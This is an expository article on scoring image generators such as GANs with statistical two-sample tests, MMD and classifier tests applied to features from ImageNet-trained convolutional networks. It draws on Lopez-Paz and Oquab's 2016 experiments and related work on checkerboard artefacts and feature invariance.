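# Judging generated images with the features of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks

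## Generated images, two-sample tests and networks trained on ImageNet

An image generator produces new pictures resembling a collection of existing ones. To judge how close the resemblance is, researchers often use a second network, a classifier trained to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The classifier converts each real and generated image into a list of numbers, the image's *features*, and researchers score the generator by comparing the two sets of lists statistically. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) proposed a method of this kind in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* and called it a "natural discriminator". Two widely quoted scores, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), use a classifier of the same family.

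### Why image generators are hard to score

Statisticians usually judge a probability model by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to data held out of training, but for many image generators this likelihood cannot be computed.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which date from 2014, are the standard case. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $g$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $d$ takes an image and outputs an estimate of the probability that it came from the real data and not from the generator. Training alternates between the two, pushing the discriminator towards correct answers and the generator towards images that the discriminator gets wrong:

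$$\min_g \max_d \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log d(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - d(g(z)))]$$

Ideally, the generator $g$ reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image. Generating an image takes one pass through $g$, but computing the probability of a given photograph under $g$ is intractable because it requires accounting for every noise vector that could produce it.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Ho, Jain and Abbeel added a little Gaussian noise to each training image in each of 1,000 steps, until almost nothing of the picture remained, and trained a network to predict the noise present at any given step. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and gradually removes the predicted noise. The model has a bound on its likelihood, but the bound is a poor guide to image quality.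 On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, Ho and his co-authors trained one version directly on the bound and another on a simplified objective. The first version could encode test images slightly more compactly, in at most 3.70 bits per colour value against 3.75, but its FID was 13.51 against 3.17 for the simplified version, where lower is better. They found that most of the code length described details that people cannot see. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) later reported competitive likelihoods together with high sample quality, so a model can have both, though having one is only weak evidence of having the other.

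Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, had already given a short argument for why this should be so. Take a good model $p$ of images and mix it with a bad one $q$ that produces white noise, so that the mixture draws from $p$ only one time in a hundred. The log-likelihood of the mixture obeys

$$\log[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \;\ge\; \log p(x) - \log 100$$

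A mixture that draws 1% of its images from a good model and 99% from noise has a log-likelihood at most $\log 100$, about 4.61 nats, below the good model's, however large the images are. Log-likelihoods of different models on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats, so the mixture would rank next to the good model. Conversely, a lookup table that replays stored training images produces convincing pictures but has a very poor likelihood on new ones.

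When researchers had no likelihood for a generator, they sometimes estimated one with a Parzen window, which smooths the generator's samples into a density and measures how much probability that density gives to test images. Theis and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Samples from a simple model built by k-means clustering scored 313, higher than the 243 scored by samples from the true distribution. A sound measure should not score a model above the true distribution, and Theis and colleagues advised against the method in general.

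The remaining option is to look at the pictures. People are good at spotting a malformed face, but Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) observed in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* that human judges tend to focus on visual quality and neglect the overall distribution. A GAN can suffer *mode collapse*, in which it produces only a few kinds of image, and someone who inspects its output one picture at a time may not notice. A useful score has to respond to both realism and variety, and it has to be computable from samples alone.

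### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data came from the same distribution. Here one set contains real photographs, drawn from a distribution $P$, and the other contains generated images, drawn from a distribution $Q$. The *null hypothesis* is that $P = Q$.

The tester first fixes a *significance level* $\alpha$, often 0.05, then computes a statistic, a number that tends to be small when the samples are similar and large when they differ. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below $\alpha$, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

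One way to estimate the p-value is to pool the two samples, draw two new samples at random from the pool, and recompute the statistic. Repeating this many times shows how the statistic varies when both samples come from the same distribution. If 12 of 1,000 such redraws give a statistic at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.012. The test then rejects the null hypothesis at $\alpha = 0.05$ but not at $\alpha = 0.01$.

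A test makes a *type I error* when it rejects a true null hypothesis, and the significance level caps the probability of this. It makes a *type II error* when it accepts a false null hypothesis. The *power* of a test is the probability that it avoids a type II error and so detects a difference that exists. Among tests with the same significance level, statisticians prefer the one with the most power.

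The power of a reasonable two-sample test approaches 1 as the samples grow. No generator matches photographs exactly, so with enough images the test will reject every generator, and rejection alone is of little use for deciding which is better. Researchers instead rank generators by the size of the test statistic, which, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab, measures how faithful the samples are.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows that at any fixed sample size there are differences no test can find. Its construction fits image generators fairly well. Suppose the test uses $m$ images from each side, and the "generator" replays images at random from a store of $m^2$ images drawn from the real distribution. With $m = 1{,}000$, the store holds a million photographs. A sample of a thousand from it contains no repeats about six times in ten, and is then indistinguishable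 from a thousand fresh photographs. Only a much larger sample, in which the same pictures start to recur, would expose the copying.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Which statistic to use is a separate choice. The classifier two-sample test uses the accuracy of a classifier that learns to tell the two samples apart. Gretton and colleagues proposed the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which needs no training. It starts from a family $\mathcal{F}$ of functions, each of which assigns a number to every image, and looks for the function whose average differs most between the two distributions:

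$$\mathrm{MMD}[\mathcal{F},P,Q] = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[f(y)]\big)$$

The family has to be rich enough to pick up any difference and restricted enough that a finite sample gives a stable answer. Gretton and colleagues built it from a *kernel* $k(x,y)$, a measure of the similarity of two data points. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, equals 1 for identical points and sinks towards 0 as they move apart. With such a family the search over functions has an exact solution, which involves only average similarities:

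$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent real images, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent generated images. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity across them.

Suppose, for example, that every image shows a dog, a cat or a bird, and the kernel is 1 when two images show the same animal and 0 otherwise. Among the real photographs, 50% show dogs, 30% cats and 20% birds. The generator produces 80% dogs, 10% cats and 10% birds.

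- Two real images match with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.
- Two generated images match with probability 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66.
- A real and a generated image match with probability 0.40 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.45.

So MMD² = 0.38 + 0.66 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.14. For this kernel, summing the squared differences in the proportions, 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², gives the same number. The score is above zero because there are too many generated dogs, even if each one is flawless.

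In practice the tester has only samples from the distributions, so they replace each expectation with an average over pairs. The usual unbiased estimate leaves out comparisons of an image with itself, so it can be negative. If the real and generated samples each contain one dog and one cat, the estimate is 0 + 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1. With thousands of images, the effect is tiny.

The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, MMD is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if they differ in other ways. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. But a low but nonzero MMD does not guarantee variety when the model cannot match the data fully. When Theis and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data with several clusters, the fit that minimised MMD covered one cluster well and missed the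 others, whereas the fit with the highest likelihood covered all the clusters as well as regions with no data. MMD is still in common use. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) lists it as a popular approach to two-sample testing, and *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) builds on it.

For photographs, a Gaussian kernel needs a distance between two images, and the obvious one, the difference in pixel values, works poorly. Theis and colleagues cropped a window of 28 by 28 pixels from each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, shifted the window diagonally by one to four pixels, and searched the original crops for the nearest match to each shifted one. The shifts hardly changed how the images looked, yet in their examples a shift of two pixels was enough to make a different image the nearest match. Xu and colleagues concluded that choosing a distance means choosing a representation,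 in which each image is first mapped to numbers that reflect its content and distances are then measured between those numbers.

### A convolutional network trained on ImageNet

The mapping comes from a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that by August 2014 the full collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, which follow the noun hierarchy of the lexical database WordNet. Most networks learn from a smaller version that the organisers of an annual competition fixed in 2012. It has 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training images and one label per image. The organisers gathered the pictures from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each showed the category it was meant to show. A check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels.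 The categories are uneven, with 120 breeds of dog included to test fine distinctions.

A convolutional network processes such a photograph in layers. Each layer has a set of *filters*, small blocks of adjustable weights. The first layer slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the values underneath by the weights and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, a *feature map*, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's maps, so it responds to combinations of patterns.

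ResNet-34, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), is a convenient example because Lopez-Paz and Oquab used it. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, moving them two pixels at a time, and produces 64 maps of 112 by 112. *Max-pooling* then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps to 56 by 56. The next 32 layers use filters of 3 by 3. Along the way the maps shrink to 28, 14 and finally 7 positions on a side, while the number of filters per layer grows from 64 to 128, 256 and 512. The "residual" in the title refers to shortcuts that add the input of each pair of layers to its output. These shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error rate on ImageNet from 28.54% to 25.03%. Without them, it made more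 errors than an 18-layer network, which had an error rate of 27.94%.

After the last of these layers there are 512 maps of 7 by 7. *Global average pooling* replaces each map by its mean and leaves 512 numbers. This is the final feature vector, the part that matters most for judging generated images. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed this kind of pooling, noted that it sums out spatial information and so makes the network more robust to shifts of the input, the very thing that upsets pixel distances. A last layer computes from the 512 numbers one score $s_i$ for each category, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

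$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{s_j}}$$

During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in all the layers over hundreds of thousands of small steps to raise the probability of the correct label. This process does not involve generated images.

Two other networks are common in this field. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, which has 16 to 19 layers of weights and uses 3 by 3 filters. VGG is simpler than ResNet-34, but its 19-layer version needs 19.6 billion multiplications and additions per image, compared with 3.6 billion for ResNet-34. Simonyan and Zisserman published the trained weights and showed that the network's features also worked well on other datasets. Inception-v3, a Google network whose layers run several branches in parallel, is the network that the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)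 is named after. When Xu and colleagues compared real and GAN images, features from ResNet-34, VGG and Inception led to very similar results.

Researchers describe a network in this role as *pretrained* and *fixed*. It is pretrained because its weights come from earlier training for another purpose, and fixed because the user does not adjust those weights further. The network then acts as a *feature extractor* that gives an image the same features whichever generator is being tested. The features that a GAN's discriminator gives an image can change during training, because its weights change along with the generator's.

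## From raw pixels to network features: the 2016 proposal

A score needs a test statistic as well as features, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab chose the accuracy of a second classifier. They credit the general idea to Friedman, who reduced two-sample testing to classification in 2003. In their GAN experiments, they first applied the method to raw pixels, but it could not separate good generators from bad ones, so they turned to network features.

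### The classifier two-sample test

If real and generated images come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guess which is which. A *classifier two-sample test* (C2ST) turns this observation into a procedure. The tester takes $n$ real images and $n$ generated ones, and then:

1. labels each real image 0 and each generated image 1;
2. shuffles the $2n$ images and splits them into a training part and a test part of $n_{te}$ images;
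3. trains a classifier $f$ on the training part, so that $f(z)$ estimates the probability that image $z$ is a generated one;
4. applies $f$ to the test part, guesses "generated" wherever $f(z) > 1/2$, and records the share of correct guesses;
5. compares this share with what pure guessing would produce.

In symbols, the statistic is

$$\hat t = \frac{1}{n_{te}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{te}} \mathbb{I}\big[\,\mathbb{I}(f(z_i) > \tfrac12) = l_i\,\big]$$

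where $l_i$ is the label of image $z_i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The split in step 2 is essential. A flexible classifier can memorise the labels of its training images and score highly on them even when $P = Q$, but memorised labels are no help on new images.

Step 5 needs no redrawing of samples. When $P = Q$, the labels have nothing to do with the images, so each test image amounts to a coin toss, whatever the classifier. The number of correct guesses then follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2, and for large $n_{te}$ the accuracy is approximately normal:

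$$\hat t \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\frac12, \frac{1}{4 n_{te}}\Big)$$

The tester rejects the null hypothesis when the accuracy exceeds $\frac12 + \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/(2\sqrt{n_{te}})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 1,000 test images and $\alpha = 0.05$, this threshold is 0.5 + 1.645/63.2, or about 52.6%.

The power of the test depends on how far the classifier's true accuracy lies above one half. If the true accuracy is $\frac12 + \varepsilon$, Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that

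$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n_{te}} - \tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14 - \varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

Suppose the true accuracy is 53%, so that $\varepsilon = 0.03$, and the test part again holds 1,000 images. The numerator is 0.949 − 0.822 = 0.126, the denominator is 0.499, and the power is $\Phi(0.25)$, or about 60%, so the test would miss the difference about four times in ten. With 10,000 test images, the threshold drops to 50.8% and the test would detect the same difference almost every time.

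The formula also implies a trade-off, because images used for training can't be used for the test. Suppose the tester has 2,000 images. Training on 1,000 of them gives the 53% classifier and the 60% power above. If training on 1,500 raised the true accuracy to 54%, only 500 images would remain for the test, and the power would fall to about 56%.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab used two kinds of classifier, a neural network with one hidden layer and a *k-nearest-neighbour* classifier, which gives each test image the most common label among the $k$ training images closest to it. They set $k$ to about the square root of the number of training images. They checked the neural version on articles from a machine-learning conference, at $\alpha = 0.01$ and over 500 trials. When both samples came from the same subject area, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 0.2% of trials. When the samples came from different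 areas, it rejected the null hypothesis in every trial of all five comparisons, which used between 138 and 394 test articles. A standard MMD test had a power between 88% and 100% on the same comparisons.

Accuracy is also easier to interpret than MMD, since it is the share of images that the classifier sorts correctly. Individual values of $f(z)$ show which generated images are easiest to recognise.

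### Weaknesses of accuracy as a statistic

*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) points out that at typical sample sizes accuracy can take only a few distinct values, which reduces the test's power. With 20 test images and $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, the tester has to require 15 correct answers, because guessing produces 14 or more in 5.8% of cases. Guessing produces 15 or more in only 2.1% of cases, so the test is stricter than it needs to be. With thousands of images this effect becomes negligible.

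Accuracy also ignores the classifier's confidence, so a test image with $f(z) = 0.51$ counts as much as one with $f(z) = 0.99$. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) replaces accuracy with the classifier's mean log-odds on one sample minus its mean log-odds on the other. In its experiments, this statistic outperformed accuracy. It also compared well with MMD under a Gaussian kernel in some settings, such as telling generated handwritten digits from real ones. Another option is to train a network to supply the kernel for an MMD test. According to *MMD-B-Fair* (2022), this family of tests is strictly more general than classifier tests and tends to work better in practice.

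The drawback of setting aside data for training has become clearer now that newer tests avoid it. In the experiments of *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), the classifier tests train on half of each sample, while two recent kernel tests, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, use the whole sample for testing.

The classifier test is still common, including outside image generation. In *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026), physicists train a small network to tell a generative model's output from test data. They report its accuracy and the area under its ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. For synthetic data, *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) recommends training the generator on one part of the original data, then having the classifier compare the generator's output with data the generator has not used. *Generative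 Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) notes that a result near 0.5 could mean either that the generator is faithful or that the classifier has failed to learn the relevant differences.

### The experiment on raw pixels

A GAN's discriminator is very close to a classifier two-sample test, but it is poorly suited to evaluating the finished generator because it trained alongside it and may have overfitted to particular artefacts that the generator produced. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore withheld some real images from the GAN's training, then used them with an equal number of generated images to train and test a new classifier.

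Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) applied this to DCGANs (deep convolutional GANs), a popular design from 2015. They trained one group of models on bedroom photographs from LSUN, a large collection of scenes, and the other on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of face photographs. They varied the number of filters in the generator (32, 64 or 96), the number in the discriminator (32, 64 or 96) and the length of training (1, 10, 50, 100 or 200 passes through the data). This made 45 models per dataset, from barely trained networks to ones with convincing output. They scored each model on 10,000 held-out examples using MMD, the nearest-neighbour classifier and the neural network. The October 2016 version of their work, *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests for GAN Evaluation and Causal Discovery*, lists every model's scores.

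On raw pixels, all three tests separated real from generated images almost perfectly for every DCGAN, however good its images looked, so the tests could not rank the generators. Lopez-Paz and Oquab attributed this to checkerboard-like artefacts in the generated images, which were enough to distinguish even attractive ones from real images.

### Where checkerboards come from

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explained the pattern at about the same time. A generator usually starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it layer by layer. The standard enlarging operation, called deconvolution or transposed convolution, uses each point of the small grid to paint a square of the larger one. The width of the square is the *kernel size*, and the distance between neighbouring squares is the *stride*. When the stride does not divide the kernel size evenly,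 the squares overlap unevenly.

With a kernel size of three and a stride of two, successive points in a single row contribute to pixels 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and so on. Away from the ends of the row, each even-numbered pixel therefore receives contributions from two points and each odd-numbered pixel from one. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions and others only one, in a regular grid. Stacking several such layers can produce artefacts at several scales.

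A network could in principle learn weights that cancel the pattern, but Odena and his co-authors found that this is difficult in practice. A kernel size divisible by the stride helps only partly, because networks with even overlap often learn weights that cause similar, milder artefacts. The pattern tends to be strongest in vivid colours, because a layer can produce the average colour through a constant term, and the further a colour is from that average, the more the uneven painting has to contribute.

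Two observations suggest that the enlarging operation, rather than adversarial training, is the main cause. The checkerboards appear even in the output of an untrained generator with random weights. They also disappear when the designer replaces deconvolution with *resize-convolution*, which first enlarges the grid by copying each value to its new neighbours and then applies an ordinary convolution. Training can still add to the problem when the discriminator's first layer skips every other position, because the signal it passes back to the generator can then contain a checkerboard.

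A better enlarging layer might not have fixed the pixel test, however. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes over the data, froze the generator each time, and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose pictures looked remarkably good.

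Their explanation is geometric and does not depend on checkerboards. Suppose a generator turns 100 random numbers into a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 values. Its possible outputs form a set of at most 100 dimensions in a space of 12,288, like a thin thread in a large room. There is good evidence that real photographs also occupy a thin set. Two threads may cross at a few points, but a point picked at random on one almost never lies on the other. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that under these conditions, provided the two sets do not line up exactly, a perfect discriminator exists. This is true however close together the sets are, so the best achievable accuracy cannot be used to measure the distance between them.

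### The same tests on ResNet-34 features

In a second round of experiments, Lopez-Paz and Oquab passed every real and generated image through a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet and ran the three tests on the resulting features. This time the scores varied. For each dataset, the table lists the best model according to each test, followed by one of the models that failed to learn. The two numbers in each model's name are the filter counts of the generator and the discriminator. Lower scores are better, and 50% is ideal for the two classifiers.

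| Model | MMD | Nearest neighbours | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, 32/32, 200 passes | 0.012 | 79.8% | 96.4% |
| LSUN, 96/64, 100 passes | 0.019 | 67.0% | 98.3% |
| LSUN, 96/32, 50 passes | 0.024 | 74.8% | 94.9% |
| LSUN, 96/96, 200 passes | 0.849 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| LFW, 32/64, 200 passes | 0.015 | 81.7% | 98.7% |
| LFW, 96/64, 50 passes | 0.024 | 69.7% | 97.1% |
| LFW, 64/64, 100 passes | 0.020 | 78.4% | 95.0% |
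| LFW, 96/96, 200 passes | 0.923 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

All three tests identified the same failures. On each dataset, two combinations of sizes had an MMD above 0.6 at every length of training, and all four had the largest discriminator. The tests could also detect a model that was getting worse. On LSUN, the model with 32 generator filters and 64 discriminator filters had an MMD of 0.020 after 50 passes, 0.032 after 100 and 0.048 after 200. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 80.4% to 93.6% and then 96.2% over the same period, so a developer watching either number would have stopped training early.

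The tests rank the good models differently. On each dataset, each test puts a different model first, and the bedroom model with the lowest MMD is only 15th of 45 by nearest neighbours. The neural network hardly distinguishes between models, since its accuracy never falls below 94.9%, so most of the information in the ranking comes from MMD and the nearest-neighbour classifier.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab wrote that the rankings are difficult to evaluate objectively, and offered them as an aid to early stopping and to choosing between models. They compared the rankings with pictures from each model but did not ask a panel of people to rate the pictures. The classifier's individual predictions did look sensible, since the generated images it took for real, though with little confidence, looked better than those it confidently marked as generated.

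They also warned about memorisation, because a generator that replays its training photographs would score close to 50%, the ideal result. In the version for the 2017 ICLR conference, Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommended running the test twice, once against the generator's training images and once against held-out images, and preferring generators for which both statistics are small and equal. This catches a generator whose output is closer to its training images than to new ones, but not a replay from a very large store, as in Gretton and colleagues' construction. A later version instead advises choosing the simplest model among those that produce good samples.

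Accuracy can also saturate, as it did on pixels and nearly did for the neural network on features. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest two substitutes for such cases. One is a margin classifier of finite norm, whose output can change only at a limited rate between points, so its score still depends on how far apart the samples are. The other is the area under the classifier's training curve. If the classifier reaches 100% accuracy for two generators, the better generator is the one for which it took far longer.

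### "Based only on natural image statistics"

Lopez-Paz and Oquab justified the change from pixels to features by claiming that reusing a network trained on natural images ensures that the test tells real from generated images "based only on natural image statistics". They gave Gabor filters and edge detectors as examples. They argued that judging how natural an image looks requires a "natural discriminator".

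The argument does not justify the word "only". A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its borders, and networks trained on photographs usually develop such filters. But a checkerboard also has edges at regular intervals, and a filter for fine stripes responds to it just as it would to a striped shirt. Training on photographs determines a network's filters, but it does not prevent them from responding to patterns that photographs lack. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network discards such artefacts.

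What features can do in principle follows from a standard result about the best possible classifier. The *total variation distance* between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \frac12 \int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The best classifier chooses "real" wherever the density $p$ is larger than $q$, and "generated" elsewhere. With equal numbers of each, it is right with probability $\frac12\int \max(p,q)\,dx$. Since $\max(p,q) = \frac12(p+q) + \frac12|p-q|$, the integral equals $1 + \mathrm{TV}$, and

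$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) states the formula, in terms of the error rate, as a "folklore" lemma. If any classifier has true accuracy $a$, then TV is at least $2a - 1$, a bound that *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) derives for real and generated samples. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses the same connection between classification and TV to check the fidelity of generated data.

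Applying a fixed feature extractor $\varphi$ to every image cannot increase the TV between the two distributions. Any set of feature vectors $B$ has the same probability as the set of images that $\varphi$ maps into $B$, so any difference in probability between the two feature distributions already exists between the two image distributions. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove the equivalent result for classifiers, that no processing of the input can improve the accuracy of the optimal classifier. So if features give a better test, they must do so by discarding differences or by making the remaining ones easier to find with a limited number of images.

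A toy example shows both effects. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, an artefact $a$ and a content value $c$. In real images, $a = 0$ and $c$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two generators both leave a faint trace, $a = 0.01$, in every image. The good one produces content with mean 0.2 and the bad one content with mean 2, both with variance 1. A classifier that uses $a$ is always right, so for both generators TV is 1 and the best accuracy is 100%.

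A feature extractor that outputs $c$ and drops $a$ changes this. The best accuracy on $c$ alone is $\Phi(\delta/2)$, where $\delta$ is the shift in the mean. That gives 54.0% for the good generator and 84.1% for the bad one, so discarding information lets the test rank them.

To see the effect of limited data, hide the content value among many coordinates of pure noise that are distributed identically in real and generated images. Turgeman and Tirer analysed a simple classifier for this situation. It averages the training points of each class and assigns a new point to the nearer average. With $N$ training points per class, $d$ coordinates and $S = \delta^2/4$, its accuracy is approximately

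$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac1N + \frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2} + 1}}\right)$$

ResNet-34 reduces 150,528 input numbers to 512 features. The table uses these two values of $d$ and 1,000 training images of each kind.

| | Good generator | Bad generator |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy, artefact and content | 100% | 100% |
| Best possible accuracy, content alone | 54.0% | 84.1% |
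| Trained classifier, content among 150,528 coordinates | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Trained classifier, content among 512 coordinates | 50.8% | 81.4% |

The last two rows have no artefact, and the content differs by the same amount in both, yet the gap between the generators grows from under 5 percentage points to more than 30. The classifier would need about 293,000 training images of each kind, instead of 1,000, to reach 81.4% with all 150,528 coordinates.

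Turgeman and Tirer proved that in this setting such a reduction lowers the approximate error for every finite $N$, and that the advantage vanishes as $N$ goes to infinity. They found the same pattern with real networks. In one experiment they added noise to photographs from a subset of ImageNet and trained an encoder, without labels, to turn each one into 256 numbers. A small classifier trained on those numbers made fewer errors than a ResNet-50 trained on the noisy images, and the benefit was greatest at intermediate amounts of training data. However, the theorem assumes that the reduction preserves the whole difference between the two classes. The encoder had also trained on the same kind of noisy images it later processed, whereas an ImageNet network used to judge a GAN has never trained on generated images.

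A feature extractor is therefore useful for judging generators only if it discards differences that do not matter, such as a faint checkerboard, and keeps those that do, such as a bed with no legs. If an artefact survives, every generator scores close to 100%, as on pixels. If the content is lost, a bad generator scores close to 50% and passes.

Which differences matter depends on the purpose. For someone trying to expose fake photographs, the checkerboard would be the most useful difference. Physics researchers sometimes process the input with the opposite aim to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), they can give the classifier additional quantities that are known to be hard for a generative model to learn, which makes the model's flaws easier to find.

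The 2016 scores suggest that ResNet-34 met the first condition only partly, if at all. On its features, the neural network reached at least 94.9% accuracy for every DCGAN, so by the bound above, the TV between real and generated features was about 0.9 or more even for the best models. Either the features still carried traces of the artefacts, or the content of these early GANs' images was itself that far from real photographs, and the accuracies alone are not enough to tell which. The nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracies were much lower, down to 67.0%, which is consistent with a large TV because a weaker classifier detects less of the difference. Its ranking of the models, like MMD's, reflects how much of the difference shows up in distances between feature vectors.

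## What a pretrained convolutional network keeps and discards

The DCGAN scores from 2016 did not show whether ResNet-34's features still carried the generators' artefacts. The network is trained only to predict the correct label, so a faint grid that does not affect the label can pass through every layer without increasing the training loss. Most experiments that test what the features retain make controlled changes to images and measure how the features change.

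### From edges to objects

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, looked for the patterns that activate each part of an eight-layer network they had trained on ImageNet. For a given feature map, they found the nine strongest responses to the validation photographs, then ran the network's steps in reverse to show the structure that had caused each response.

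The first layer of a pretrained convolutional network holds filters for edges and blobs of colour. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) notes that these appear with many datasets and tasks, so they owe little to ImageNet. The early layers also discard very little. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) reconstructed pictures from the output of each layer and found the first few layers almost exactly invertible. An invertible mapping leaves the total variation distance between real and generated images unchanged, so a classifier given these features could tell them apart as well as one given pixels. Distances between early features, like pixel distances, can be large between an image and a slightly altered copy. When Zeiler and Fergus shifted, scaled and rotated five photographs, small changes had a large effect on the first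 layer.

The next layers combine edges. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the second layer responded to corners and to edges joined with colours, and the third to textures such as mesh and printed text. According to *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), units in the low to middle layers of VGG-19 respond to a periodic texture wherever its stripes fall. ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-34, has much less of this tolerance. A unit with this tolerance still responds to a checkerboard artefact, whatever its alignment.

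Later layers are tuned to the categories. The fourth layer had maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had maps for whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. One map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background of pictures that otherwise had little in common. A test on late features can therefore detect a missing part, a wrong object or an odd setting. Small shifts in position changed the top feature layer far less than the first, so position matters less here. However, the network's output was generally not stable under rotation unless the object was symmetrical.

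The late layers of an ImageNet-trained network keep more than the object's category. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from the layers of AlexNet, an ImageNet network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Reconstructions from higher layers had less fine detail, and the error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Colour and the rough position of objects still appeared in reconstructions from the final 1,000 outputs. Some of this information may have come from the second network, which had learned what photographs look like. A similar network, given features computed from greyscale pictures, often coloured sky and grass correctly.

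When AlexNet's own weights were also trained to rebuild the images, the errors for the higher layers fell sharply. Much of the information loss therefore comes from what AlexNet was originally trained for, not from the size of its layers.

### Averaging over positions

ResNet-34 ends with 512 maps of 7 by 7 positions and replaces each map with its mean, so rearranging the 49 values in a map doesn't change the feature. The feature can still depend on how an object is put together, because each of the 49 values can already depend on the whole picture. The filter sizes and strides give each value a theoretical field of view of 899 pixels, about four times the width of the input. Whether the network uses this width depends on its training.

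The averaging also changes which flaws stand out. Suppose that the value at each position varies between images with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other positions. The average of 49 such values has a standard deviation of 1/7. Now compare two flawed generators:

- The first leaves a faint grid everywhere, which raises all 49 values by 0.2. The average also rises by 0.2, or 1.4 standard deviations, and the best threshold on this one feature sorts 76% of images correctly.
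- The second draws one malformed hand, which raises a single value by 2. The average rises by 2/49, or 0.29 standard deviations, and the best threshold sorts 56% correctly.

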